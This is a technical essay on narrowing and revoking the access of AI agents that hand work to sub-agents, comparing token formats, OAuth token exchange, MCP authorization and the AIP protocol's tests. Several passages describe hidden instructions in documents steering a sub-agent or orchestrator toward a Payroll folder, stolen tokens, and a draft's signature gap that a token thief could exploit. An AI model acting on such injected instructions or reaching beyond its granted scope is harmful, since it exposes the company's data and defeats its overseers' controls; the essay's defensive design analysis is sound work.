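I3 has no tolerance for the end time, so a token stops working when the file service's clock reaches that time. If that clock is 20 seconds slow, the sub-agent can read Project_X until 12:10:20.

If a thief copies a token at 12:02, along with any key needed to use it, the thief can use it until it expires. That is eight minutes for the sub-agent's token and 4 hours and 58 minutes for the orchestrator's, about 37 times as long.

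Software can still do a lot in eight minutes. The blog API Evangelist (2026) notes that a 15-minute token allows 90,000 actions at a hundred actions a second. At that rate, the thief could make 48,000 requests with the sub-agent's token and nearly 1.8 million with the orchestrator's. If Project_X contained 400 documents, the thief could copy them all in four seconds, and the 12:10 deadline would protect only what people added or changed later.

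A deadline therefore works better with a rate limit. If the file service limited each token to ten documents a minute, the thief would get about 80 of the 400 before 12:10. The service has to count requests to enforce the limit, but a rough count in its own memory is good enough.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Prakash's Biscuit-based Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) recommends tokens that last less than an hour, and typically only minutes for a short-lived sub-agent. Niyikiza suggests that the first token should last for the whole task, and that the token an agent uses to call a tool should last only as long as one call should take. But nobody knows exactly how long an agent will take, and Tomašev and colleagues expect some delegated tasks to run for days or weeks.

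Suppose the sub-agent needs until 12:25 to summarize the documents, but its token expires at 12:10 and the file service starts refusing its requests. The orchestrator can make another token from its own without contacting the issuer, which takes little more than a signature and a message. The orchestrator has to be running to do this, so a company can't start a long sub-task and then shut the orchestrator down.

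Renewal also gives the orchestrator a regular chance to check on the sub-agent. If the summaries look strange, the orchestrator can decline to renew the token, and the sub-agent loses access at the next deadline without anyone revoking it. Renewing every token automatically removes this check, so a sub-agent misled by a hidden instruction would keep its access all afternoon through repeated ten-minute renewals.

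Replacing the orchestrator's own token takes more work, because only the issuer can do it. The replacement doesn't extend the sub-agents' tokens, because each contains a hash of the old parent token. The orchestrator has to make new ones, and so does any sub-agent that has delegated part of its work. If a task lasts a week, uses 50 sub-agents and replaces the orchestrator's token every hour, the issuer makes 168 tokens and the orchestrator makes 8,400. Computers can easily handle those numbers. The bigger risk is that all 51 agents stop if the issuer is down for more than an hour. Niyikiza accepts that systems with unreliable connections may need longer lifetimes, which would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

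A token can also expire halfway through a job. An orchestrator that was renaming 60 documents might lose access after 30, leaving the rest with their old names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents regularly save a snapshot of their work to shared storage, so that another agent can take over from one that performs badly. The same snapshots would help an agent resume its work after getting a new token.

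Niyikiza warns that a token that lasts a day gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its permissions are.

### Revocation lists

Revocation means cancelling a token before it expires. The company usually does this by adding the token's identifier to a revocation list, which verifiers check before accepting a token. The company can remove an entry once the token would have expired anyway, so short deadlines also keep the list short.

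For biscuits, the Eclipse Foundation's Rust library uses each block's unique signature as its identifier. The sub-agent's biscuit might have these, shortened here:

```
authority block         a1
orchestrator's block    b7
```

If the company puts b7 on the list, it cancels the sub-agent's token and every token made from it, because they all contain that block. The orchestrator's token doesn't contain b7, so it keeps working. Putting a1 on the list would cancel the orchestrator's token and every token made from it. In both cases, the company doesn't need to know how many narrower tokens exist or who has them.

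The company has to list a block that the misbehaving agent can't remove. If the sub-agent appends its own block, c3, and the company lists only that one, the sub-agent can go back to the token that ends with b7, append a different block and continue making requests.

Macaroons are less convenient for revoking individual tokens. If the orchestrator adds the same three caveats for two sub-agents, they get identical macaroons, and a verifier can't cancel one without cancelling the other. The orchestrator could prevent this by adding a unique comment to each.

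A sub-agent with an AAT has to present the tokens above its own, so a verifier could check all their identifiers against a list of revoked tokens. The June draft leaves revocation out, but it sketches how a later document might cancel a token and its descendants without cancelling unrelated tokens that the same agent holds. AIP's identity documents, which publish an agent's keys, can include the address of a revocation list, but Prakash's software doesn't check it.

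Under UCAN's revocation specification, whoever issued a delegation in a chain may revoke it, but can't undo the revocation. An issuer who revokes a delegation by mistake has to make a new one. Because revocations are permanent, verifiers only ever add entries to their revocation lists. They can pass entries to one another in any order, and a message that arrives late can't make a revoked token valid again.

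Some developers don't want cancelling a key or token to cancel the tokens derived from it. The software company Ory lets customers make temporary tokens from a longer-lasting key. Ory's *Token derivation security* explains that cancelling the key blocks new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire. Ory chose this design so that cancelling one key doesn't end thousands of sessions at once. This makes sense when a company replaces its keys routinely, but it is less helpful after a theft, because any tokens the thief has already made also keep working.

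Ory can refuse to make new tokens because customers have to ask for them. An orchestrator that narrows its token offline doesn't ask anyone, so the company can't stop it from making new tokens and has to make sure that verifiers reject them.

Adding a token's ancestor to the company's revocation list also doesn't block every credential a thief may have obtained. API Evangelist notes that an intruder may already have exchanged a stolen token for other credentials. If a different service issued those in another format, they won't contain the listed identifier.

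### Immediate or offline

Tomašev and colleagues want delegation systems to have automatic circuit breakers. If an agent's reputation score suddenly drops, or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, its tokens "should be immediately invalidated across the delegation chain". Immediate invalidation conflicts with checking tokens offline.

A file service that has received no message since noon can't determine whether the company cancelled a sub-agent's token at 12:05. When the sub-agent presents the token a second later, the service has only the token, the request, its own keys and the time, which are the same whether or not the company cancelled the token. It therefore has to give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts the token, a cancellation doesn't take effect immediately, but if it refuses, it turns away the sub-agent even when the token is still valid. Better cryptography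 wouldn't help, because the service still wouldn't have been told about a cancellation made elsewhere.

Niyikiza calls this trade-off inherent in offline verification. A company can still choose a point between the extremes, for instance by having the file service download the revocation list every minute:

| How the file service checks | Sub-agent's token, cancelled at 12:05 | Orchestrator's token, cancelled at 12:05 |
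|---|---|---|
| Token and clock only | Works until 12:10 | Works until 17:00 |
| Downloads the list every minute | Works until 12:06 at the latest | Works until 12:06 at the latest |
| Asks a central service about every request | Stops at the next request | Stops at the next request |

The list saves at most five minutes for the sub-agent but almost five hours for the orchestrator. So a company that gives sub-agents short-lived tokens could reasonably let those tokens expire and maintain a list mainly for the longer-lived tokens at the top of each chain.

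The times in the second row depend on a working network. If the file service can't download the list, it can keep using the old one, but newly cancelled tokens will still work. It can instead refuse all requests until the list is available, but then a network fault stops every agent. The best choice probably depends on the action. A service might accept a slightly old list for reading a project document but require a current one before paying an invoice.

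Another option is to send each cancellation to the verifiers as soon as it happens. This is faster than waiting for the next download, but if no message arrives, a verifier can't tell whether nobody has cancelled anything or the connection has failed. Ardur's *revocation v0.1*, a specification for controlling agents while they run, therefore combines short token lifetimes, a published list of token statuses, messages about new cancellations and, optionally, a log that makes tampering easier to detect. If the messages and the list both fail, the token still expires.

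### What happens when an agent oversteps

Tomašev and colleagues also write that their proposed token, which they would base on a macaroon or biscuit, "would get invalidated" if a sub-agent tried to exceed its limits. But refusing a request doesn't change a macaroon or biscuit. After the file service refuses a request for Payroll, the sub-agent can still use the same token to open another document in Project_X.

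A company could add this behaviour itself. The file service would put the token on the revocation list after a refusal, and other verifiers would receive the update after the usual delay. An attempt to open Payroll is worth investigating, since a sub-agent instructed to summarize Project_X had no reason to make it.

But attackers could also exploit automatic cancellation. Anyone who could hide an instruction in a document could make the sub-agent ask for Payroll, so that it would lose its token and fail to finish the summary. If the cancellation covered the orchestrator too, one such document could stop the whole management report. A thief who stole a bearer token could do the same by making a forbidden request. Agents also make innocent mistakes, such as getting a folder's name wrong. A more careful policy might be to alert a person after the first refusal and, after several, cancel only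 the sub-agent's token.

### Five dollars, ten times

Spending limits seem to belong in a token. In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrator with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a helper $0.10. AIP stores these amounts in whole cents because Biscuit's logic language has no decimals.

Each amount is a ceiling for one token, and nothing reduces it when the agent spends money. The verifier checks that the budget isn't negative but doesn't add up past spending, which Prakash leaves to the software that runs the agents. After the helper has spent the money and finished its work, it can append a block with its own report of the actual cost, $0.03 in the example.

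Suppose an orchestrator with $5 starts ten sub-agents and gives each a $5 token. Every token is valid because none exceeds the orchestrator's own limit, but together the sub-agents can spend $50. If each sub-agent starts ten more in the same way, those hundred can spend $500. The total could be even higher if the verifier checks each purchase separately, because a single sub-agent could then spend $5 repeatedly.

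The containment rule, C(child) ⊆ C(parent), can't prevent this because it compares the requests that two tokens allow, one request at a time. "Spend at most $5 in total" is a limit on all the requests ever made with any of the tokens, and no single token contains that history. The same is true of a limit on the number of calls. Niyikiza states that AATs don't restrict how many times an agent uses a tool, and recommends separate rate limits and monitoring.

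Storing the remaining balance in the token would not work either, because after the first purchase an agent could discard the updated copy and present the original again.

### Splitting the money

The simplest remedy is for the orchestrator to divide its budget in advance and give each of the ten sub-agents $0.50. Somebody still has to add up each sub-agent's purchases, but if each token works at only one shop, that shop can do it without sharing records with the others.

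The split protects the company from its sub-agents but not from the orchestrator. A verifier checks one chain at a time, so it can't detect whether the orchestrator has made ten $0.50 tokens or a thousand. The orchestrator's software has to subtract each token's limit from the remaining budget correctly, preferably in ordinary code that the language model can't change.

Splitting the budget can also leave money unused. One sub-agent may run out while another has spent only $0.10. The second can't just hand back its remaining $0.40, because it might keep a copy of its token. The orchestrator can safely reuse that money only after the token has expired or the shop has confirmed that it will no longer accept the token.

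### Tokens that work once

With single-use tokens, the verifier doesn't need to keep a running total. The orchestrator could make ten tokens, each good for one purchase of up to $0.50. The shop records the identifier of each token it accepts and refuses any token whose identifier is already recorded. If the shop has several servers, they need to share this record, as they do for preventing replays.

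The record of used proofs isn't enough to enforce single use, because the holder of an AAT can sign a new proof for every purchase. The shop has to record the token itself and check the whole chain. A sub-agent with a single-use token that allows delegation could make three child tokens from it, each with an identifier the shop has never seen. If the shop checked only the last token in each chain, it would accept all three. A biscuit's holder could do the same by appending different blocks.

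If the shop marks a token as used and the payment then fails, the sub-agent needs another token. If the shop takes the payment first and crashes before marking the token, the sub-agent may be able to buy twice. The shop can avoid this by recording the payment and the token's use in a single database operation, so that either both are recorded or neither is.

### One ledger

The most reliable remedy is a central ledger with one balance for the orchestrator's original grant. Every chain includes the issuer's first token or block, so the ledger can use that token or block's identifier as an account number and doesn't need a list of sub-agents. When a sub-agent tries to buy something, the shop sends the ledger a request to deduct the price, and the request fails if the balance is too low.

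The check and the deduction have to happen as one step. Otherwise, if two sub-agents each asked to spend $4 at the same moment, both requests could pass the check against a $5 balance, and the company would pay $8. When a price isn't known in advance, such as the cost of a long answer from a language model, the ledger can reserve the highest possible price and then release whatever isn't spent.

The remedies differ most when the orchestrator itself goes wrong:

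| Arrangement | Most that misled sub-agents can spend | Most that a misled orchestrator can cause |
|---|---|---|
| $5 in each token, and nobody adds up | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| $0.50 for each of ten sub-agents, counted per token | $5 | No fixed limit |
| Ten single-use tokens of $0.50 | $5 | No fixed limit |
| One $5 balance in a ledger | $5 | $5 |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping losses with AP2, a payment protocol in which a person or agent signs a "mandate" that authorizes another agent to spend money. A $5 mandate limits the loss to $5 only if whoever settles the payments keeps a running total in a ledger.

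A ledger makes each purchase depend on the network, but a shop usually has to contact a bank or payment company anyway. The delay of contacting the ledger matters more for cheap, frequent actions, such as thousands of searches at a fraction of a cent each. For these, the ledger could give each server a small allowance to spend without contacting it first. With ten servers and an allowance of $0.10 each, at most $1 of the $5 would be set aside in allowances at any time, and total spending could never exceed $5.

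## Narrowing by the holder or by an authorization server

A company that needs a central ledger to cap spending could also have a central server make its tokens, instead of having its agents make their own. OAuth already works this way. The authorization server issues every access token, and a program that wants a weaker one for another program can ask the server for it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), which the IETF published as RFC 8693, defines a standard way to ask.

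### A server makes the sub-agent's token

Suppose a manager called Dana asked for the management report, and the orchestrator has an access token that lets it act for Dana. At noon it sends the authorization server this request, simplified here:

```
request type:   token exchange
subject token:  the orchestrator's access token
actor token:    a token identifying the sub-agent
audience:       file-service
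scope:          project_x.read
```

The subject token represents the person the work is for, and the actor token identifies the program that will do it. The server checks both, confirms that the request comes from the orchestrator, and looks up the company's policy. If the policy allows the hand-over, the server signs a new token:

```
issuer (iss):           company authorization server
audience (aud):         file-service
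user (sub):             dana@example.com
current actor (act):    sub-agent
    earlier actor (act):    orchestrator
scope:                  project_x.read
expires (exp):          12:10
```

The orchestrator passes this token to the sub-agent, which presents it to the file service. The file service can check the token's signature with the authorization server's public key, so only the hand-over requires a call to the authorization server.

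The standard request has no field for an end time, so the orchestrator can't ask for a 12:10 deadline. Either an administrator has to configure the server to give sub-agents ten-minute tokens, or the company has to add its own field to the request.

If the orchestrator leaves out the actor token, the new token names only Dana, and the file service can't tell whether Dana or an agent opened the document. Jones calls this "impersonation" and uses "delegation" for tokens that name both the user and the agent. Even when the request includes an actor token, the server may issue a token without the actor's name, because the standard lets each company decide whether to include it.

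The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. This can be useful because the server could give the sub-agent access to a translation service that the orchestrator has never used, which no holder could do by narrowing a macaroon or an AAT. But the limit then depends entirely on the server's policy, and a mistake in that policy could give the sub-agent a valid token for writing to Payroll.

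### Why the earlier actors don't limit access

The sub-agent's token has one actor nested inside another. If the sub-agent delegated part of its work, the next exchange would make the new agent the outermost actor and nest the other two inside it. The nested names therefore record who passed the job to whom.

Under Jones's rules, the file service must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors in this history are "informational only". If the company lets no agent but the orchestrator open a certain folder, a mention of the orchestrator in the sub-agent's token doesn't give the sub-agent access. If the company distrusts a contractor's agent, the file service also can't refuse a job on the grounds that the agent once handled it. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange instead.

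The history wouldn't be much use for limiting access anyway, because it lists names but no permissions. The file service can't tell from the history what the orchestrator was allowed to do, so it can't check that the sub-agent is allowed to do less. The agents don't sign their entries either, so an auditor has to trust that the server recorded them correctly.

Some proposals would make the history more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve it from one exchange to the next, some of which let a service verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that several kinds of OAuth token describe actors in the same way.

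Asor's *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026), the September draft on Agent Delegation Chains, objects that a nested list of actors can't enforce narrowing over a chain of hand-overs. It can't, but the authorization server takes part in every hand-over and can enforce narrowing itself. The objection is stronger when a chain passes through several companies' servers, or when the file service's operator would rather not trust a server to enforce the narrowing.

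### Permissions with more detail

A scope such as "project_x.read" is only a label, and a company with a thousand folders would need thousands of them. Labels also combine too broadly. If the orchestrator requests "read" and "write" at both the file service and the calendar, it is requesting both permissions at both services.

Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, allow a structured description instead:

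```
{
  "type": "folder_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "Project_X"
}
```

The company decides what "folder_access" means, and the authorization server needs code to handle it. The standard doesn't define when one description is narrower than another. The server's programmers therefore have to solve the same comparison problems as the designers of AATs, but in only one program.

These descriptions can also help with approvals. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a new draft for situations such as an agent trying to send a $5,000 wire transfer. In the running example, the file service would refuse the second sub-agent's request for the salary total and return a signed description of the request. The agent's software would forward this to the authorization server, which would ask the finance manager and, if the manager approves, issue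 a token for that operation alone. Unlike a macaroon's ticket, this description comes from the file service, so a misled orchestrator can't name the wrong folder.

Transaction tokens carry information about a request to the internal programs that help handle it. For example, when the file service gets a request, it may call a search index and a virus scanner. The token records who started the request, for what purpose and with what details. It is short-lived, works only inside one organization, and doesn't change as it passes between programs. It would let the search index identify whose request it was handling, but it wouldn't help the orchestrator give the sub-agent less access.

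### Which approach suits agents better

| | Server makes each token | Holder narrows its own |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | One network call per hand-over | A short calculation |
| If the server is down | No new hand-overs | Hand-overs continue until the holder's token expires |
| Central policy | Applies at every hand-over | Applies when the server issues the first token |
| Revocation | Server can refuse new tokens, but verifiers need news about old ones | Verifiers need news about all cancelled tokens |
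| Audit | One log of all hand-overs | Verifiers see only the tokens that agents use |
| Other organizations | Each server must trust the other | Verifiers need the issuer's public key and must understand its conditions |
| Existing software | Several products | New libraries for agents and verifiers |

Delay is a weak argument against using an authorization server. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an orchestrator that starts 200 sub-agents one after another waits ten seconds, and much less if it sends the requests together. Each sub-agent will probably take longer than ten seconds on its first few documents.

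Outages are more serious. If the authorization server is down from 11:55 to 12:15, the orchestrator can't get a token for the sub-agent at noon, whereas with a macaroon or an AAT it could narrow its own token. But the company's employees probably log in through the same server, so the company already has good reason to keep it running. Agents that narrow their own tokens also need a server to renew the original token, though less often.

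But when an exchange fails, developers are tempted to give the sub-agent the orchestrator's own token. Narrowing a token offline is about as easy as copying it, so they have less reason to skip the narrowing.

The best argument for the server is control. If someone notices at 12:05 that the orchestrator is behaving strangely, an administrator can block it at the authorization server, and it will get no more tokens for anyone. An orchestrator with an AAT could keep signing new ones until every verifier had received the cancellation. The server can also enforce limits across sub-agents, which a verifier that checks one chain at a time can't do. For example, the server can refuse to give tokens to an eleventh sub-agent, or prevent a $5 budget from being divided into more than ten parts.

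But blocking new tokens doesn't cancel old ones. Jones's standard creates no lasting link between the token submitted in an exchange and the one issued, so cancelling the orchestrator's token may not affect the sub-agent's. Each company has to decide whether cancelling the first token also cancels the second.

The server also has very little information about the job. The orchestrator has read the task and worked out that the sub-agent needs Project_X. If a hidden instruction makes the orchestrator ask for Payroll instead, the server receives an ordinary-looking request from an agent with permission to use Payroll. FusionAuth's login and authorization software can record the purpose a program gives when it asks for a token. That record would help an investigator, but a misled orchestrator might give a misleading purpose.

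FusionAuth's log also includes every attempted exchange. A chain of AATs contains signed evidence of each hand-over, which is better proof than a server's log entry, but the company sees that evidence only when an agent presents the chain. If the orchestrator made fifty tokens that nobody used, only the orchestrator's records would show them.

To name the sub-agent in a token, the authorization server has to be able to identify it, but registering hundreds of short-lived agents a day by hand is impractical. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) suggests that the platform running the agents should vouch for each one, so that an administrator only has to tell the server once to trust the platform. The proposal covers only agents working on their own behalf, so an agent working for Dana would need something more.

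### When the files belong to another company

Suppose one document for the report is on a contractor's file server. Under a standard called OAuth identity chaining, the orchestrator exchanges its token at its own company's authorization server for a short-lived grant addressed to the contractor's authorization server, then exchanges that grant there for an access token. DeCock explains that the contractor's server receives the identity of whoever originally authorized the request and confirmation that the company's server vouches for it.

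Both servers have to be running, and the contractor must have agreed to trust the company's server. In return, the contractor can apply its own policy before it gives any agent access.

AATs avoid such calls for later hand-overs, since the contractor's file server can verify a whole chain with one public key. But the company doesn't own the files, so the contractor's own server still has to issue the first token, unless the contractor has agreed to accept one signed by the company.

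### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the authorization-server model. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, makes authorization optional. A tool server that uses it over the web must check that each token is meant for that server, and the agent's software must name the server when it requests the token. A tool that runs as a program on the agent's own machine should instead get its credentials from its local environment, such as a setting on that machine.

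Read literally, the rules exclude tokens that agents make themselves. An agent's software may send a tool server only tokens from that server's own authorization server, and an AAT signed by the orchestrator isn't one. A company could put the chain in a tool's arguments or write an extension to MCP, but an ordinary MCP server would have no code to check the chain.

A tool server also can't forward an agent's token to another service, because the Model Context Protocol's security rules require a separate token. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the specification leaves each developer to work out how a tool server gets that token on a user's behalf. As of May, a request to add token exchange for this purpose was open on the project's site.

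MCP also has a procedure for widening access. When a token doesn't cover a request, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs. Software acting for a user should then try to get a new token with both those scopes and the ones it asked for before. So if a hidden instruction sends the sub-agent to Payroll, the server's refusal could lead to a message asking Dana to approve access. The authorization server or Dana can still refuse, but the Agentic AI Foundation warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many approval requests accept them without looking. A sub-agent that needs only one folder would be safer if its software treated the refusal as final.

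The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension removes many of these prompts. An employee logs in once, and the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, decides which tool servers the employee's agent may use. The agent's software gets a grant from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the tool's authorization server. The extension became stable in June, and Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, named Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. WorkOS lists ten services that work with the extension through Claude, including Slack, Notion and Figma, and Okta as the only identity provider at launch. The extension gives a company central control over which tools an agent can reach, but doesn't provide a way for that agent to pass narrower access to a sub-agent.

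Outside the extension, companies can get narrower tokens with Duende IdentityServer or FusionAuth, which both support token exchange. FusionAuth added it in version 1.70 on 29 October, specifically for agents and MCP servers. Duende was still considering Rich Authorization Requests in August, so its customers could ask for a narrower scope but would have to write their own code for detailed limits.

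It is harder to find out how well tool servers follow MCP's rules. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* checks 39 public servers against 23 requirements, and had results for 611 of the 897 combinations by early November. The scans read only what each server publishes about itself, so they can show that a server advertises a feature, but they don't test whether it rejects a token meant for another service.

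### Drafts and standards in late 2026

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has no formal standing there. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the work, but the draft may still change a lot or never be finished. A finished standard is published as a numbered RFC.

By early December 2026, the main proposals had reached these stages:

| Proposal | Status |
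|---|---|
| Token exchange | Standard since 2020 (RFC 8693) |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Standard since 2023 (RFC 9396) |
| Identity chaining | Adopted by the OAuth group and approved for publication by August |
| Transaction tokens | Adopted by the OAuth group |
| The grant used in MCP's enterprise extension | Adopted by the OAuth group |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Adopted by WIMSE, the group for identifying running software |
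| Approval challenge for risky requests | Individual draft |
| AATs | Individual draft |
| Agent Delegation Chain | Individual draft |

The server model is well ahead, and none of the adopted work in the table lets an agent narrow a token offline. This is partly because token exchange was a standard before most companies had agents. There is also a long queue of drafts. At a meeting in June, recorded in IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them about how to delegate. Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort them, and asked how many of the drafts people had deployed and how many were AI-generated. The chair said that existing group documents would take priority and that new ones needed people willing to implement them.

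The OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group was examining whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement. The meeting on 14 September was about a proposal to prove possession of a key with HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Unlike a DPoP proof, the signature can cover a hash of the request's body. Flanagan stresses that discussing a proposal didn't mean the group had accepted it.

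Some people want to extend OAuth and others want to replace it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by people from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Dick Hardt told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need. His alternative, AAuth, already had three deployments by then and has since become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a separate proposal, also called AAuth, that extends OAuth (Flanagan, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, 2026).

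### The Agent Delegation Chain draft

Asor's draft tries to fit offline narrowing into OAuth. Each token in the chain is an OAuth access token with a few extra fields, and its permissions use the format from Rich Authorization Requests. The sub-agent's token might contain this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "agent_delegation",
  "scopes": ["files.read"],
  "constraints": [{"key": "folder", "one_of": ["Project_X"]}]
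}]
```

As with AATs, each token contains a hash of its parent, and the verifier compares every neighbouring pair. Unlike in the basic AAT format, a child token can add a constraint on something its parent didn't mention, so the orchestrator could limit a search to 20 results even if the issuer hadn't planned for it.

A scope can end in an asterisk, as in "files.*", which covers "files.read" but not "filesystem.read" because a dot must follow "files". The draft's "prefix" constraint doesn't require a separator after the prefix, so a folder prefix of "Project_X" would also match "Project_X_old".

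A more serious gap in the September version is that its verification steps require a trusted key for the first token's signature but don't specify whose key must sign the later tokens. In AATs, each later token must be signed with the key of the parent token's holder. If a verifier accepted any valid signature, someone who had copied the orchestrator's token could sign a child token for their own key and use it. Programmers would need to add the missing rule before relying on the draft.

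### A server first, then the agents

Asor describes online and offline delegation as "two halves of one design". When a server doesn't take part in every hand-over, the hashes and comparisons let the verifier work out from the chain what each agent has. These checks are redundant if a server does take part in every hand-over, because it already has that information.

A company can use both methods in the same job. When Dana asks for the report, the authorization server could apply the company's policy and issue the orchestrator a token for Project_X alone. The orchestrator could then make any number of narrower tokens for its sub-agents offline. To get the salary total, it would have to go back to the server, which could ask the finance manager. The company would decide which hand-overs need a server by what it leaves out of the first token. Since that token doesn't cover Payroll, a misled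 orchestrator couldn't give anyone access to it on its own.

Another arrangement puts the authorization server at the end of the chain. Token exchange accepts tokens of any type, including ones from other issuers, so an authorization server with the right code could take a chain of AATs from the sub-agent, check it, and return an ordinary access token with the same limits. An existing MCP server could accept that token because it would come from its own authorization server. The sub-agent would need one network call before its first request, even if ten agents had passed the work along offline. The ordinary token wouldn't contain the chain, so the authorization server would have to save a copy in case someone later needed to know who had delegated what.

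## Systems built for agents and what their tests show

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has a specification, working code in Python and Rust, and test results, so readers can compare the claims made for it with what the software does. Prakash published the tests in March 2026 and revised the rules that August in the Internet-Draft *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026).

### Two tokens and an identity document

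For a single hand-over, AIP uses an ordinary signed JSON Web Token. The token names the issuer and the receiving agent, lists the allowed tools, and sets a spending ceiling, a maximum depth and an expiry time. If that agent may need to pass work on, AIP uses a biscuit instead. Each hand-over then adds a block that allows the same tools or fewer and must state the hand-over's purpose.

A holder can't turn the first kind of token into the second. The issuer has to make a new one, so an orchestrator that receives a simple token can't narrow it offline.

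Verifiers use AIP's identity documents to find an issuer's public key, because a biscuit doesn't specify where the key is. A long-lived agent has a name based on a web address, such as `aip:web:example.com/agents/research-analyst`. Its owner publishes an identity document at a fixed place on that website, with the agent's public keys, the dates they are valid and the ways to send the agent tokens. A sub-agent that exists for only a few minutes can use its public key as its name, so nobody has to publish a document for it.

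A tool server can therefore check tokens from a company it has never dealt with, if it trusts whoever controls that company's domain. It still needs network access, because the August draft lets a verifier keep a copy of an identity document for at most five minutes. If the issuer's website is down for longer than that, a verifier that follows the rule can't confirm the key. An issuer that uses its key as its name avoids this problem, but can't replace the key without changing its name.

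Each document also carries a signature made with the agent's own key. Prakash writes that this would expose a forged document even if an attacker took over the website. But that works only if the verifier already knows the real key. Otherwise, the attacker could put a new key in the document and sign with that.

### From a user to a search tool

In Prakash's main example, a person at one company asks an orchestrator to research a topic, and the orchestrator uses a specialist agent from another company. The token the specialist receives contains roughly this:

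```
block 0   issuer:      the person's system
          tools:       search, email
          budget:      $5.00
          max depth:   3
          ends:        in 30 minutes

block 1   delegator:   orchestrator
          delegate:    research-analyst
          tools:       search
          budget:      $1.00
          purpose:     research on climate policy
```

The person's system signs block 0, and the orchestrator appends block 1. The specialist then sends a search request to an MCP server, with the token in a separate X-AIP-Token header. The server fetches the public key of the person's system, verifies the signatures on both blocks, and checks the tool, the depth and the time. It then runs the search. It would refuse a request to send an email, because block 1 leaves that tool out.

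An ordinary MCP server has no code for checking these tokens. The Agent Identity Protocol's software package includes a proxy that sits in front of the server, checks each token and forwards only the requests it accepts, so developers don't have to change the server.

When the specialist finishes, it can append a completion record with a hash of its result, the cost and the amount of text the model processed. Anyone who receives the result can hash it to check that it matches the record, but the hash doesn't establish that the research was any good. The record also has a field for the verification method, with values such as "self_reported" and "human_verified", but the specialist fills it in. Prakash suggests that the delegator or an outside reviewer add a signed confirmation, but doesn't require one.

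### Whose signature is on a block?

An ordinary biscuit signature can't show a later investigator that the orchestrator added block 1, because it is made with a throwaway key that is passed along with the token. The March paper states that each agent signs its block "with its own key", which would solve the problem.

AIP's published example doesn't do that. A program that adds a block supplies the delegator's name as plain text but no private key, and the only key the program checking the token receives is the issuer's public key. AIP's Rust version uses the Eclipse Foundation's Rust library, whose ordinary function for appending a block also takes only the block's contents.

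The August rules leave the same gap. One of their seven verification steps compares the issuer's key with its identity document, but none does this for the orchestrator or any later agent. Yet Prakash writes that a token that passes all seven establishes "the identity of each delegator and delegate in the chain."

If the specialist appended a block that named the orchestrator as delegator and a third agent as delegate, all seven steps would still succeed. Nobody would gain any access, but if search results leaked, a company that relied on the chain could blame the wrong agent. AATs avoid this because the verifier checks each child token with the key named in its parent. AIP could avoid it too if agents used Biscuit's third-party signatures and verifiers required them.

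The gap also weakens revocation. Prakash writes that removing a key from an identity document invalidates every token signed with that key. If the company removed the orchestrator's key, this would invalidate tokens the orchestrator had issued, but not blocks it had appended to other issuers' tokens, because those blocks don't carry its signature.

The August draft states other limits more plainly. It says AIP tokens are bearer tokens and forbids developers to describe AIP verification as authenticating the presenter. This rule is correct, though odd for something called an identity protocol. The draft leaves proof of possession to other standards.

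It also corrects the March paper's claim that signatures alone stop an agent from widening its authority. Verifiers must now compare each block's limits with those of the previous block. The March draft required this comparison but did not define it, and independent implementations differed.

### Size and speed

Prakash ran all the March tests on one Apple computer. For biscuits, the software repeated each measurement 100 times at every depth from zero to five hand-overs:

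| Hand-overs | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Time to verify, Python | Time to verify, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Size and time both grow steadily, with each hand-over after the first adding about 340 to 380 bytes. Rust is usually faster than Python. Prakash attributes the cases where Python is faster to the Rust library evaluating the logic more thoroughly, which would mean the two versions aren't doing quite the same work. The single-hop token is smaller, at 356 bytes, and took an average of 0.049 ms to verify in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python over 1,000 runs.

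A chain of AATs is much bigger. Niyikiza puts each token at 1 to 4 KB, so the six tokens for five hand-overs would total 6 to 24 KB. Many proxies and load balancers in front of web services allow only 4 to 8 KB of headers, which is enough for AIP's 2.4 KB. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures don't describe the same permissions, but a biscuit's later blocks have the advantage of containing only what is new.

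AIP tokens can also grow too large, for instance if they list hundreds of tools. For tokens over 4 KB, the sender can put a web address in the header and let the server fetch the token from there. This requires another network call.

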